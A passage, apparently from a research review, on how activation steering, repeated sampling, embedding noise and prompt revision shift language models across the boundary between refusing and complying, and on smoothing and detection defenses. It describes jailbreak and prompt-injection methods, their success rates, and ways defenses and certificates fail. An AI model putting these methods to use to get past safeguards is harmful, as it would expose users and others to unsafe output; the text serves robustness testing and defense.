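The average refusal rate rises at every step, so an operator who looks only at that would choose m = 3. At that strength, the model answers 10 of the requests 40% of the time, compared with 5% without steering. An attacker who can try many requests will look for these 10. The lowest refusal rate for any request is therefore a better guide than the average, and it peaks at m = 1.

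If the operator could recognize the 10 requests in advance, steering only the other 90 at m = 3 would raise the average to 98.6%. But requests that reverse can be hard to find. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen requests reverses, up to about 1% of similar requests still might. That estimate does not cover attackers' requests, because attackers do not choose them at random.

### Useful vectors that weaken refusal

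A steering vector can work as intended and still make a model less safe. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. The first, a compliance vector, came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. The second, a JSON vector, came from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. For example, the compliance vector reduced Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

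They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety, but it raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector, although the attacker could neither see nor change the steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but those tests used only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 20% is five more successes and could be due to chance.

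Xiong and colleagues explain these results with a safety margin. Suppose a model refuses when a score w·h, calculated from the activation h, is above a threshold. Steering shifts this score in proportion to m, as in the Bayesian model. A negative shift moves harmful requests closer to the threshold, so a weaker jailbreak can push them across it. In a two-dimensional map of activations, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58% under the JSON vector. Crossing over on the map is a poor predictor of harm, because such maps distort distances and the two shares are almost equal even though the compliance vector generally did more damage.

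Overlap with the refusal direction may predict side effects better. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made contrastive vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness by averaging the differences between activations for two opposite answers to the same questions. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave them 100 harmful requests, both plain and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

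A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering would affect attack success. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful, so a developer who subtracts this vector to make a model more tolerant could make it easier to jailbreak. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a better predictor. Under one template, the correlation between this overlap and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models, but the smallest showed no clear relationship. The researchers calculated the change from only the two extreme steering strengths, so a success rate that rose and fell back between them would count as no effect.

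Li and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, but this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25% in the larger models. If the overlap caused the whole side effect, removing it should have eliminated the change. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore the part they removed. The overlap could also be partly a marker for some other property of the vectors.

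### A vector from harmful training

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied a more obviously dangerous kind of vector. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same coding requests, and added that average to the original model's activations. On 313 harmful requests, the original model gave replies that were both harmful and coherent 0% of the time, the fine-tuned model 19.8% and the steered model 23.3%. The steered version also gave more such replies than the fine-tuned version in the five other models they tested. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect.

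Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment because a steering vector derived from coding affected responses to requests about crime, disinformation and other topics. But the test requests were themselves harmful, so the results mainly show a broad loss of refusal.

The share of coherent harmful replies rose from 0.3% at m = 1 to 37.4% at m = 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at m = 3 and 0% at m = 5, where only 4 of the 313 replies were coherent enough to count. The exact values are uncertain, because the main comparison, also at m = 3, gave 23.3%. An operator who tested only m = 1 and m = 5 would have concluded that the vector was almost harmless.

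### From chat to agents

Operators usually choose a steering strength by testing single chat replies, but may then deploy the model as an agent that calls tools over many steps. A common measure of how well steering transfers is the gain ratio, which is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argues that a single ratio cannot describe a curved response. For example, if the effect at strength m is sigmoid(2(m − 4)) in chat and sigmoid(2(m − 5)) in the agent, the two curves differ only by a shift of 1.

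| m | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 98% | 0.98 |

A researcher who tests only m = 3 would conclude that steering barely works in agents, and one who tests only m = 7 would conclude that it transfers almost perfectly.

Pinto measured whole response curves in both settings, steering some models toward refusal and others away from it. In all five cases in the gain-ratio comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, it ranged from about 10 to 0.8. The table gives the switching points. Each model has its own unit of strength, so the two numbers can be compared only within a row.

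| Model | Steering | Switching point in chat | Switching point in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |

In four rows, the agent switches at a clearly lower strength than in chat. Llama switches at a higher one, so m = 5 is past its switching point in chat but short of it in the agent. However, the 95% interval for Llama's shift includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. The upper plateaus of the fitted curves differ by at most 1.3 percentage points between the two settings, so the location of the switch changes much more than its final level. In three of the five cases the curve also changes shape,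 since the shift at a quarter of the full response differs from the shift at three quarters.

Steering so strong that the text breaks down can also make the switching point appear to shift when it hasn't. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in an agent setting, the measured response rose to almost 100% at a strength of 30 and returned to zero at 43, where the text had broken down. A fitted curve put the switching point about 20 units higher for the agent than for chat, but the observed halfway points suggested it was lower. Pinto excluded this case.

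The cause of the shifts is unknown. Differences in the length of the activations did not explain them, and Pinto's prediction that Gemma would shift upward was wrong. The agent format was also not the only difference between the prompts, since only the chat prompt contained a directive about compliance. Because even the direction of the shift is hard to predict, operators need to measure the curve again in the setting where they will use the model.

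### Whether prompts can reproduce a steered state

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never match those of any prompt. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the ordinary activation on the other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. They ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the probability of a match is still zero across all pairs. The proof covers vectors made with the difference-of-means method. Someone could design a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

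They also searched for prompts that produce the steered activations in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary recovered prompts from their ordinary activations, but it always failed at the first token when given steered activations. Prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful answers overcame refusal in one model, but they moved its activations further from the steered ones. Examples and steering can therefore have similar effects on behavior, as in the Bayesian model, without producing the same internal state.

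Prompting the unsteered model is therefore not an adequate test of a steered one, so developers need to test the model with the steering switched on. A model that resists prompt-based attacks can also still be vulnerable to steering. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B whose training made it more robust to internal disturbances. A simple prompt-based attack never succeeded against it, but steering succeeded on 91% of harmful requests.

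The proof rules out only exact matches between the activations produced by steering and those produced by prompts, so a prompt could still cause the same behavior. It might produce almost the same activation, or a very different one that leads to the same reply. The proof also applies to steering of any nonzero strength, even if it is too weak to change a word of the reply. In the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the prompt-based attack succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%. Success with steering therefore does not by itself show whether users can get the same result through prompts. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out exact matches in models that store numbers in a few bits.

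### Steering only some requests

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to a stored pattern for harmful requests. This creates a new threshold, where a slight change in a request can switch the steering from off to full strength.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods on seven kinds of jailbreak. CAST raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 21% to 67%, but accuracy on two sets of math problems fell to 0% in all three models tested. The paper attributes this to CAST mistaking math problems for harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same failure. Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.0% with CAST and 32 to 83% without steering. Both groups tested CAST as a competitor to their own method, so it might have done better with a more carefully chosen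 cutoff.

Kwon and colleagues decide when to steer by averaging the activations' similarity to the refusal direction across all layers. This method left math scores almost unchanged but missed 24% of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they used only one layer in Qwen, the method triggered steering on nearly every request.

The method also changes the steering strength during the reply. It starts with a strong push toward refusal, then weakens that push while strengthening a second vector that encourages safe alternatives. The share of Llama's replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. However, 18% of these alternatives contained unsafe content, up from 8.6%. As a share of all replies to harmful requests, unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% to 13%.

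### Adjusting the strength

Other methods vary the strength of steering instead of turning it on or off. AdaSteer sets the strength for each request according to how harmful the request seems and how close it is to triggering a refusal. The chosen strength can still be wrong for a request. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, AdaSteer barely affected Llama's math performance but reduced Qwen's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 82.9% to 7.4%.

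Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, set the strength separately at each token and layer:

m = c·h + c₀

Both c and c₀ were learned from ten example replies per task. With these values, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.5% across 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% at the best fixed strength found. Scores for refusing toxic requests did not improve (94.5% and 95.0%, averaged over four models), while scores for removing refusals rose from 62% to 80%. A fixed strength may be enough for a simple push toward refusal.

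This formula avoids a jump because m changes smoothly with h. But it doesn't limit the size of m or keep it from becoming negative, so the method could steer an unusual activation very strongly or in the reverse direction. With learned strengths, even random vectors had an average score of 72% in Qwen, compared with 32% at a fixed strength. The concept used to make a vector may therefore be a poor guide to what the complete method does.

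Adjusting the steering strength at each token does not prevent side effects. When Xiong and colleagues steered models toward JSON output, they added whatever amount was needed at each token to bring the activation to the same target level along the steering vector, and jailbreaks still became more successful.

### Null-space constraints and caps

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, calculates the push from the activation itself:

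h′ = h + m·Δh

The matrix Δ is chosen so that, for an activation h, Δh is almost zero if the request is harmless and close to the refusal vector r if it is harmful. Δ responds only to directions along which harmless activations have almost no component (their null space). Because Δ is linear, an activation a fraction α of the way from a harmless request to a harmful one receives a push of about α·m·r, where m is the multiplier applied to Δh. The push therefore grows gradually along the line, but the model's reply can still switch abruptly.

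The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every request. Utility is the average score on four tests of harmless requests, including math.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks resisted | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| | Utility | 67% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks resisted | 21% | 100% | 97% |
| | Utility | 78% | 20% | 76% |
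| Gemma-2-9B | Attacks resisted | 25% | 99% | 98% |
| | Utility | 64% | 2% | 62% |

AlphaSteer combined safety and usefulness better than the other methods compared, but its protection is incomplete. In Llama, it stopped only 63% of attacks that disguise requests with a cipher, while the plain refusal vector stopped them all. It will also give little push to a harmful request whose activation resembles those of harmless ones. Because the constraint is approximate, any remaining push on harmless requests grows with m, and it may be larger for requests unlike those used to calculate Δ. Sheng and colleagues had not established whether the method works in reasoning models or much larger ones.

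A cap changes an activation only when it goes too far in some direction. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing toward an unwanted behavior and τ is the limit, the capped activation is

h′ = h − max(0, u·h − τ)·u

With a limit of τ = 3, components of 2, 3.1 and 8 along u become 2, 3 and 3. The correction is zero at the limit and grows smoothly beyond it, so the result changes slope there but doesn't jump. The correction also can't overshoot the limit, as a fixed push can. *The Assistant Axis* restricts activations in a similar way to keep models near their usual assistant persona, and reports more stable behavior in conversations that drift and under jailbreaks that assign a persona.

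A cap controls only one direction, so harmful behavior that depends on other directions can continue. The cap also works only if its limit, τ, is below the point at which behavior switches. Pinto's results suggest that a τ based on the range seen in ordinary chats may be too high or too low for an agent.

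## What the evidence means for resistance to jailbreaks

Attackers also push models gradually, by revising a prompt, adding examples as in many-shot jailbreaking, or trying again. A sharp boundary between refusing and complying could hinder them if behavior barely changes over a wide range before the boundary, because attacks that stop short of it would achieve almost nothing. It could also help them, because a small further change near the boundary flips the outcome, and tests run just before that point give little warning.

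### Repeated tries at a sharp and a gradual boundary

Both arguments can be correct, depending on how close the attacker can get. Suppose α measures how far an attack moves a model's activations from those of a plain harmful request (α = 0) toward a state in which the model complies (α = 1). Two invented models have sigmoid response curves with the same switching point, 0.5, but transition widths of 0.1 and 0.4. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

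1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 tries. The table gives the attacker's chances against the two models.

| α | Width 0.1, one try | Width 0.1, 100 tries | Width 0.4, one try | Width 0.4, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 3.6% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.2% | 71% | 25% | over 99.9% |
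| 0.6 | 99% | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can only reach α = 0.3 will probably fail against the sharp model even with 100 tries, but will almost certainly succeed against the gradual one. Having 100 tries lowers the α at which the attacker has an even chance from 0.5 to 0.39 for the sharp model and to 0.05 for the gradual one. However, the sharp model fails without warning. A tester who samples 100 of its replies at α = 0.3 will most likely see no harmful ones, even though an attack that reaches α = 0.6 works almost every time.

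### What an average refusal rate leaves out

Suppose two models each answer 1% of harmful requests on a single try. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of success on each try, so about 63% succeed within 100 tries. In the second, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the share stays at 1%. We therefore can't distinguish the two models from their single-try average.

Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them for up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

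If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, Kimi K2's initial rate of 0.59% would give 32% after 64 tries, but the measured rate was 95%. Sonnet 5's initial rate of 2.05% would give 73%, but the measured rate was 31%. Revision makes later attempts more effective, while on some tasks many attempts still fail. Ranking the agents by their resistance to fixed injections also gives the wrong order for revised ones. Fixed injections succeeded only a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, but revised ones succeeded about twice as often.

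### From polynomial to exponential growth

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how attack success grows with the number of replies an attacker samples. Without an injected prompt, the share of requests the model still resists shrinks slowly, as a power of the number of replies, but with a strong injected prompt it can shrink exponentially.

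Their explanation needs few assumptions. Let s be the probability that one reply is safe, which varies with the request and its context. The chance that all k replies are safe is s^k, so the share of requests that resist every try is the average of s^k. Only the values of s near the top of the range matter when k is large. Halder and colleagues assume that s has a highest value e^(−μ), and that the share of cases within a small fraction ε of that value is about c·ε^ν. It follows that

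share still resisting ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

where Γ extends the factorial function to fractions. If some cases are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the highest s is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest case has some risk, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

For example, suppose s is spread evenly between 0 and its highest value.

| Tries | Still resisting, highest s = 1 | Still resisting, highest s = 0.9 |
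|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.00003% |

A test with one try per request would find these two cases almost equally safe.

Halder and colleagues used two automated attacks. GCG searches for a suffix that usually looks like gibberish, and AutoDAN evolves more readable prompts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and reports similar trends for both attacks and for two sets of harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the GCG suffix changed the upper end of the distribution of s, as the explanation requires. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the power law under attack. They attribute this to the strength of its safety training relative to the attack. But when μ is small, the exponential factor stays close to 1 until k approaches 1/μ, so more tries might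 still reveal its effect.

They also built a spin-glass model to show how the two regimes could arise. A reply is a string σ of values that are each +1 or −1, and its energy is

H(σ) = −Σ J_e · (product of the values of σ in group e)

The sum runs over groups of positions, and the prompt determines the random strengths J_e. A string's probability is proportional to exp(−βH), so low-energy strings are more likely, especially when β is large. The random strengths create an energy landscape with many separate basins where probable strings gather. Halder and colleagues label some of the largest basins unsafe. An injected prompt acts like a magnetic field that favors strings near the centers of those basins. When the field is weak, some landscapes stay almost perfectly safe, which gives the power law. A strong field leaves some probability of unsafe strings in every landscape, which gives the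 exponential.

The spin glass model illustrates how an attack might redistribute probability. The curves are weak evidence for the model, because the same curves follow from the assumption about the upper end of s, without any basins or energies.

### Whether the crossover comes from the test set

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponential stretch can come from having too few test requests. If every request has some risk, the highest s in a finite test set is below 1. Eventually the hardest request is the only one the model is likely to resist, and its chance of resisting that request shrinks exponentially. When Biroli used larger subsets of the requests, the exponential stretch started later, as this explanation predicts.

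Biroli attacked five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters by adding random noise to the embeddings of harmful requests. The power law did not fit well either. Its exponent rose from 0.1 at two noisy copies to above 2 at around 100 to 1,000 copies. Biroli's alternative gives each noisy copy the following chance of producing an unsafe reply at temperature T:

p = exp(−a − b/T), with a maximum of 1

The barrier a is fixed for each request, while b varies randomly between noisy copies. After fitting this model to 100 copies per request, Biroli predicted the share of requests still resisted at up to 10,000 copies. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 in two Qwen models.

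An earlier method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 in the same test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), the source of that method, reports an average error of 1.66 when predicting success after 1,000 tries from 100 samples, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. Both methods offer a practical way to estimate risks too small to see in a short test.

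Biroli's main experiments used random noise rather than optimized prompts, so they do not rule out a special effect of injected prompts. A strong injection could raise the risk of even the hardest request, which would make the exponential stretch start earlier in a finite test set. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. When humans checked replies from Qwen2.5-3B, they found that only 14% of those flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's extrapolations worked under both judges.

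### Noise that disables jailbreaks and noise that causes them

Within the safety basins described earlier, models keep refusing plain harmful requests after small random changes to their weights. Peng and colleagues also tested existing jailbreak prompts and found that some slightly perturbed versions of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B resisted them much better than the original models did. The Llama result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

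An operator could use this fragility as a defense by perturbing the weights before each reply. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by optimizing a prompt against the original model and several perturbed versions at once. Their experiment used prompts written for the unperturbed model, so it doesn't show how well the defense would work against such an attacker.

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found similar fragility when adding noise to activations instead of weights. Disturbing the embeddings of jailbreak prompts from several attack methods stopped the prompts from working. This worked better than disturbing the text or the middle layers. The paper also reports that a detector based on this effect resisted adaptive attacks.

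But noise can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, 2026) added random noise to the embeddings of harmful prompts and sampled repeatedly. Every model they tested gave unsafe replies to every prompt in a standard set, typically within a minute for a new prompt. The attack requires access to the embeddings, which users of a closed model do not have.

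These results are compatible because the defender and the attacker use noise differently. The defense follows the majority of noisy copies, so if a jailbreak prompt occupies a thin region of compliance surrounded by refusal, most copies will land in the refusal region and the model will refuse. An attacker needs only one copy to succeed, so even if a plain harmful request sits in a wide region of refusal, the attacker can keep sampling noisy copies until one lands in a gap where the model complies.

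### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns this use of the majority into a defense with a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) gives the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the input shorter than

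R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for noise on weights. With only two answers, refuse and comply, the radius R simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). It is 2.33σ when 99% of copies agree, 1.28σ at 90%, 0.25σ at 60% and zero at 50%.

The defender has to estimate p_A from samples, which limits R further. If all 100 sampled copies refuse, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93%, so the certified radius is 1.5σ. The guarantee is also only that the majority answer stays the same within that radius, even if that answer is wrong.

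Smoothing works poorly when the region with the correct answer is thin. Suppose that, along one direction, a model answers correctly only within a distance of 1 on either side of an input. With σ = 0.5, 95% of the noisy copies stay inside this region and the certified radius is about 0.8. With σ = 1, 68% stay inside and the radius falls to about 0.5. With σ = 2, only 38% stay inside, so smoothing returns the wrong answer. Less noise keeps more copies inside, but then the defender needs many more samples to certify a useful radius.

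For text, a certificate usually counts changed words instead of measuring distance. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius of d to mean that no change of up to d words can alter the prediction. Rewriting the entire request, as an attacker can, exceeds almost any such radius.

### Smoothing prompts

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt and following the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this defense reduced the success of two suffix-based attacks to near zero. SmoothLLM's original robustness certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed.

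Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found no such cutoff. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2, with c randomly changed characters, they fitted

attack success rate ≈ 0.292·exp(−0.376·c) + 0.013

This gives 30% with no changes, 4.4% with six and 2.0% with ten. Since the curve is an average, individual suffixes could still fail abruptly at different values of c. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack rarely succeeds after enough changes. For their certificate, they also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

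A vote helps only if a single perturbed copy is more likely than not to be refused. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, show that to fail with probability at most δ, a vote over n copies is guaranteed to be sufficient if each copy's refusal probability is at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 5%, this is 89% with 10 copies and 62% with 100. If each copy's refusal probability is below one half, voting makes the defense worse. With 101 copies, the vote has a 98% chance of refusing when each copy has a 60% chance, but only a 2% chance when each copy has a 40% chance. The defense therefore creates its own sharp boundary, even if the model's refusals change gradually.

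Lin and colleagues add a second step that repairs or paraphrases each perturbed copy before the model reads it. The table gives attack success rates. PAIR uses a language model to write fluent jailbreak prompts, and the adapted version revises them against the defended model.

| Model | Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 95.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
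| | PAIR | 98% | 52% | 20% |
| | PAIR, adapted | – | 60% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 19.4% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| | PAIR | 32% | 24% | 10% |
| | PAIR, adapted | – | 28% | 12% |

In Vicuna, SmoothLLM stopped most gibberish suffixes but only about half of the fluent prompts, probably because a fluent prompt keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. It also reduced Qwen's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 31.3%, while accuracy was 58.0% with the version with repair. The guarantee in the paper's title holds only when the condition on single copies is met, and a new attack may violate that condition.

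Another way to perturb a prompt is to hide some of its tokens. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B scored 67.9% on a general knowledge test with 70% of the tokens visible, but only 34.2% with 10% visible. A certificate needs the low percentages, because a single token that the attacker controls could decide the vote if at least half of the copies include it. The paper reports certificates at higher percentages, but its theorem states a weaker condition than its proof requires. Under the condition in the proof, a model has no certified protection against even one changed token when 70% of the tokens are visible.

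### Training and detection

Training can widen the correct region, which allows smoothing to give stronger guarantees. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) finds that ordinary networks give only limited guarantees when noise is added to their internal features, and that training for resistance to noise improves those guarantees. But protection against one kind of manipulation may not carry over to another. The version of Llama-3-8B mentioned earlier, for example, resisted a prompt attack but not steering.

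*SecPO* (2026) trains models directly against prompt injections, which reduced attack success about tenfold. The attacks that still succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B took an average of 227 queries, up from 109, and cost an average of $34.90, up from $5.92. Many of these attacks presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one test, the model also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

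A system could also try to detect inputs that lie close to the boundary. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a prompt has a GCG suffix, the first token of the reply tends to have higher entropy, so the probability is spread over more alternatives. We would expect this where "Sure" and "Sorry" are almost equally likely. But a strange suffix could raise the entropy for other reasons, and an attack that goes well past the boundary could lower it again.

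In Biroli's experiments, a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, explained 69% of the variation in risk between noisy copies of the same request. This suggests that a monitor could estimate the distance to the boundary from activations, at least for the kind of noise used to train it.

### What a robustness test should report

A robustness test should report the distance to the switching point for each request, as well as the average refusal rate. Researchers can rarely measure this distance exactly, but they can bound it. A valid certificate gives a lower bound, within which no attack can change the answer, and the shortest successful attack found gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is 0.2 and the upper bound is 3, the true distance could be anywhere in between.

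As with changes to weights, a random push moves only a small part of its length in any particular direction, typically about 1/64 in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Tests with random noise, including the VISAGE score, can therefore make the boundary look much farther away than it is for an attacker who searches for the worst direction. The report should describe that search and whether a prompt can produce the push or it requires access to activations or weights.

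The transition width shows how much of the distance survives repeated tries. For a sigmoid curve and a large number of tries k, the point at which an attacker has an even chance moves closer by about

0.23 · width · ln(1.44·k)

With a width of 0.1, this is 0.11 for 100 tries and 0.22 for 10,000. With a width of 0.4, it is four times as large. The formula depends on the far tail of the curve, where refusals are almost certain and small tests produce no failures, so researchers should check it with many samples on at least some requests.

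For closed models, testers can measure distance only in edits, queries or cost, and the result depends on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compares more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and finds that attack success follows an S-shaped curve as a function of the capability gap between them. A test with a weak attacker will overestimate the distance, so testers will need to repeat it as stronger attacking models appear.
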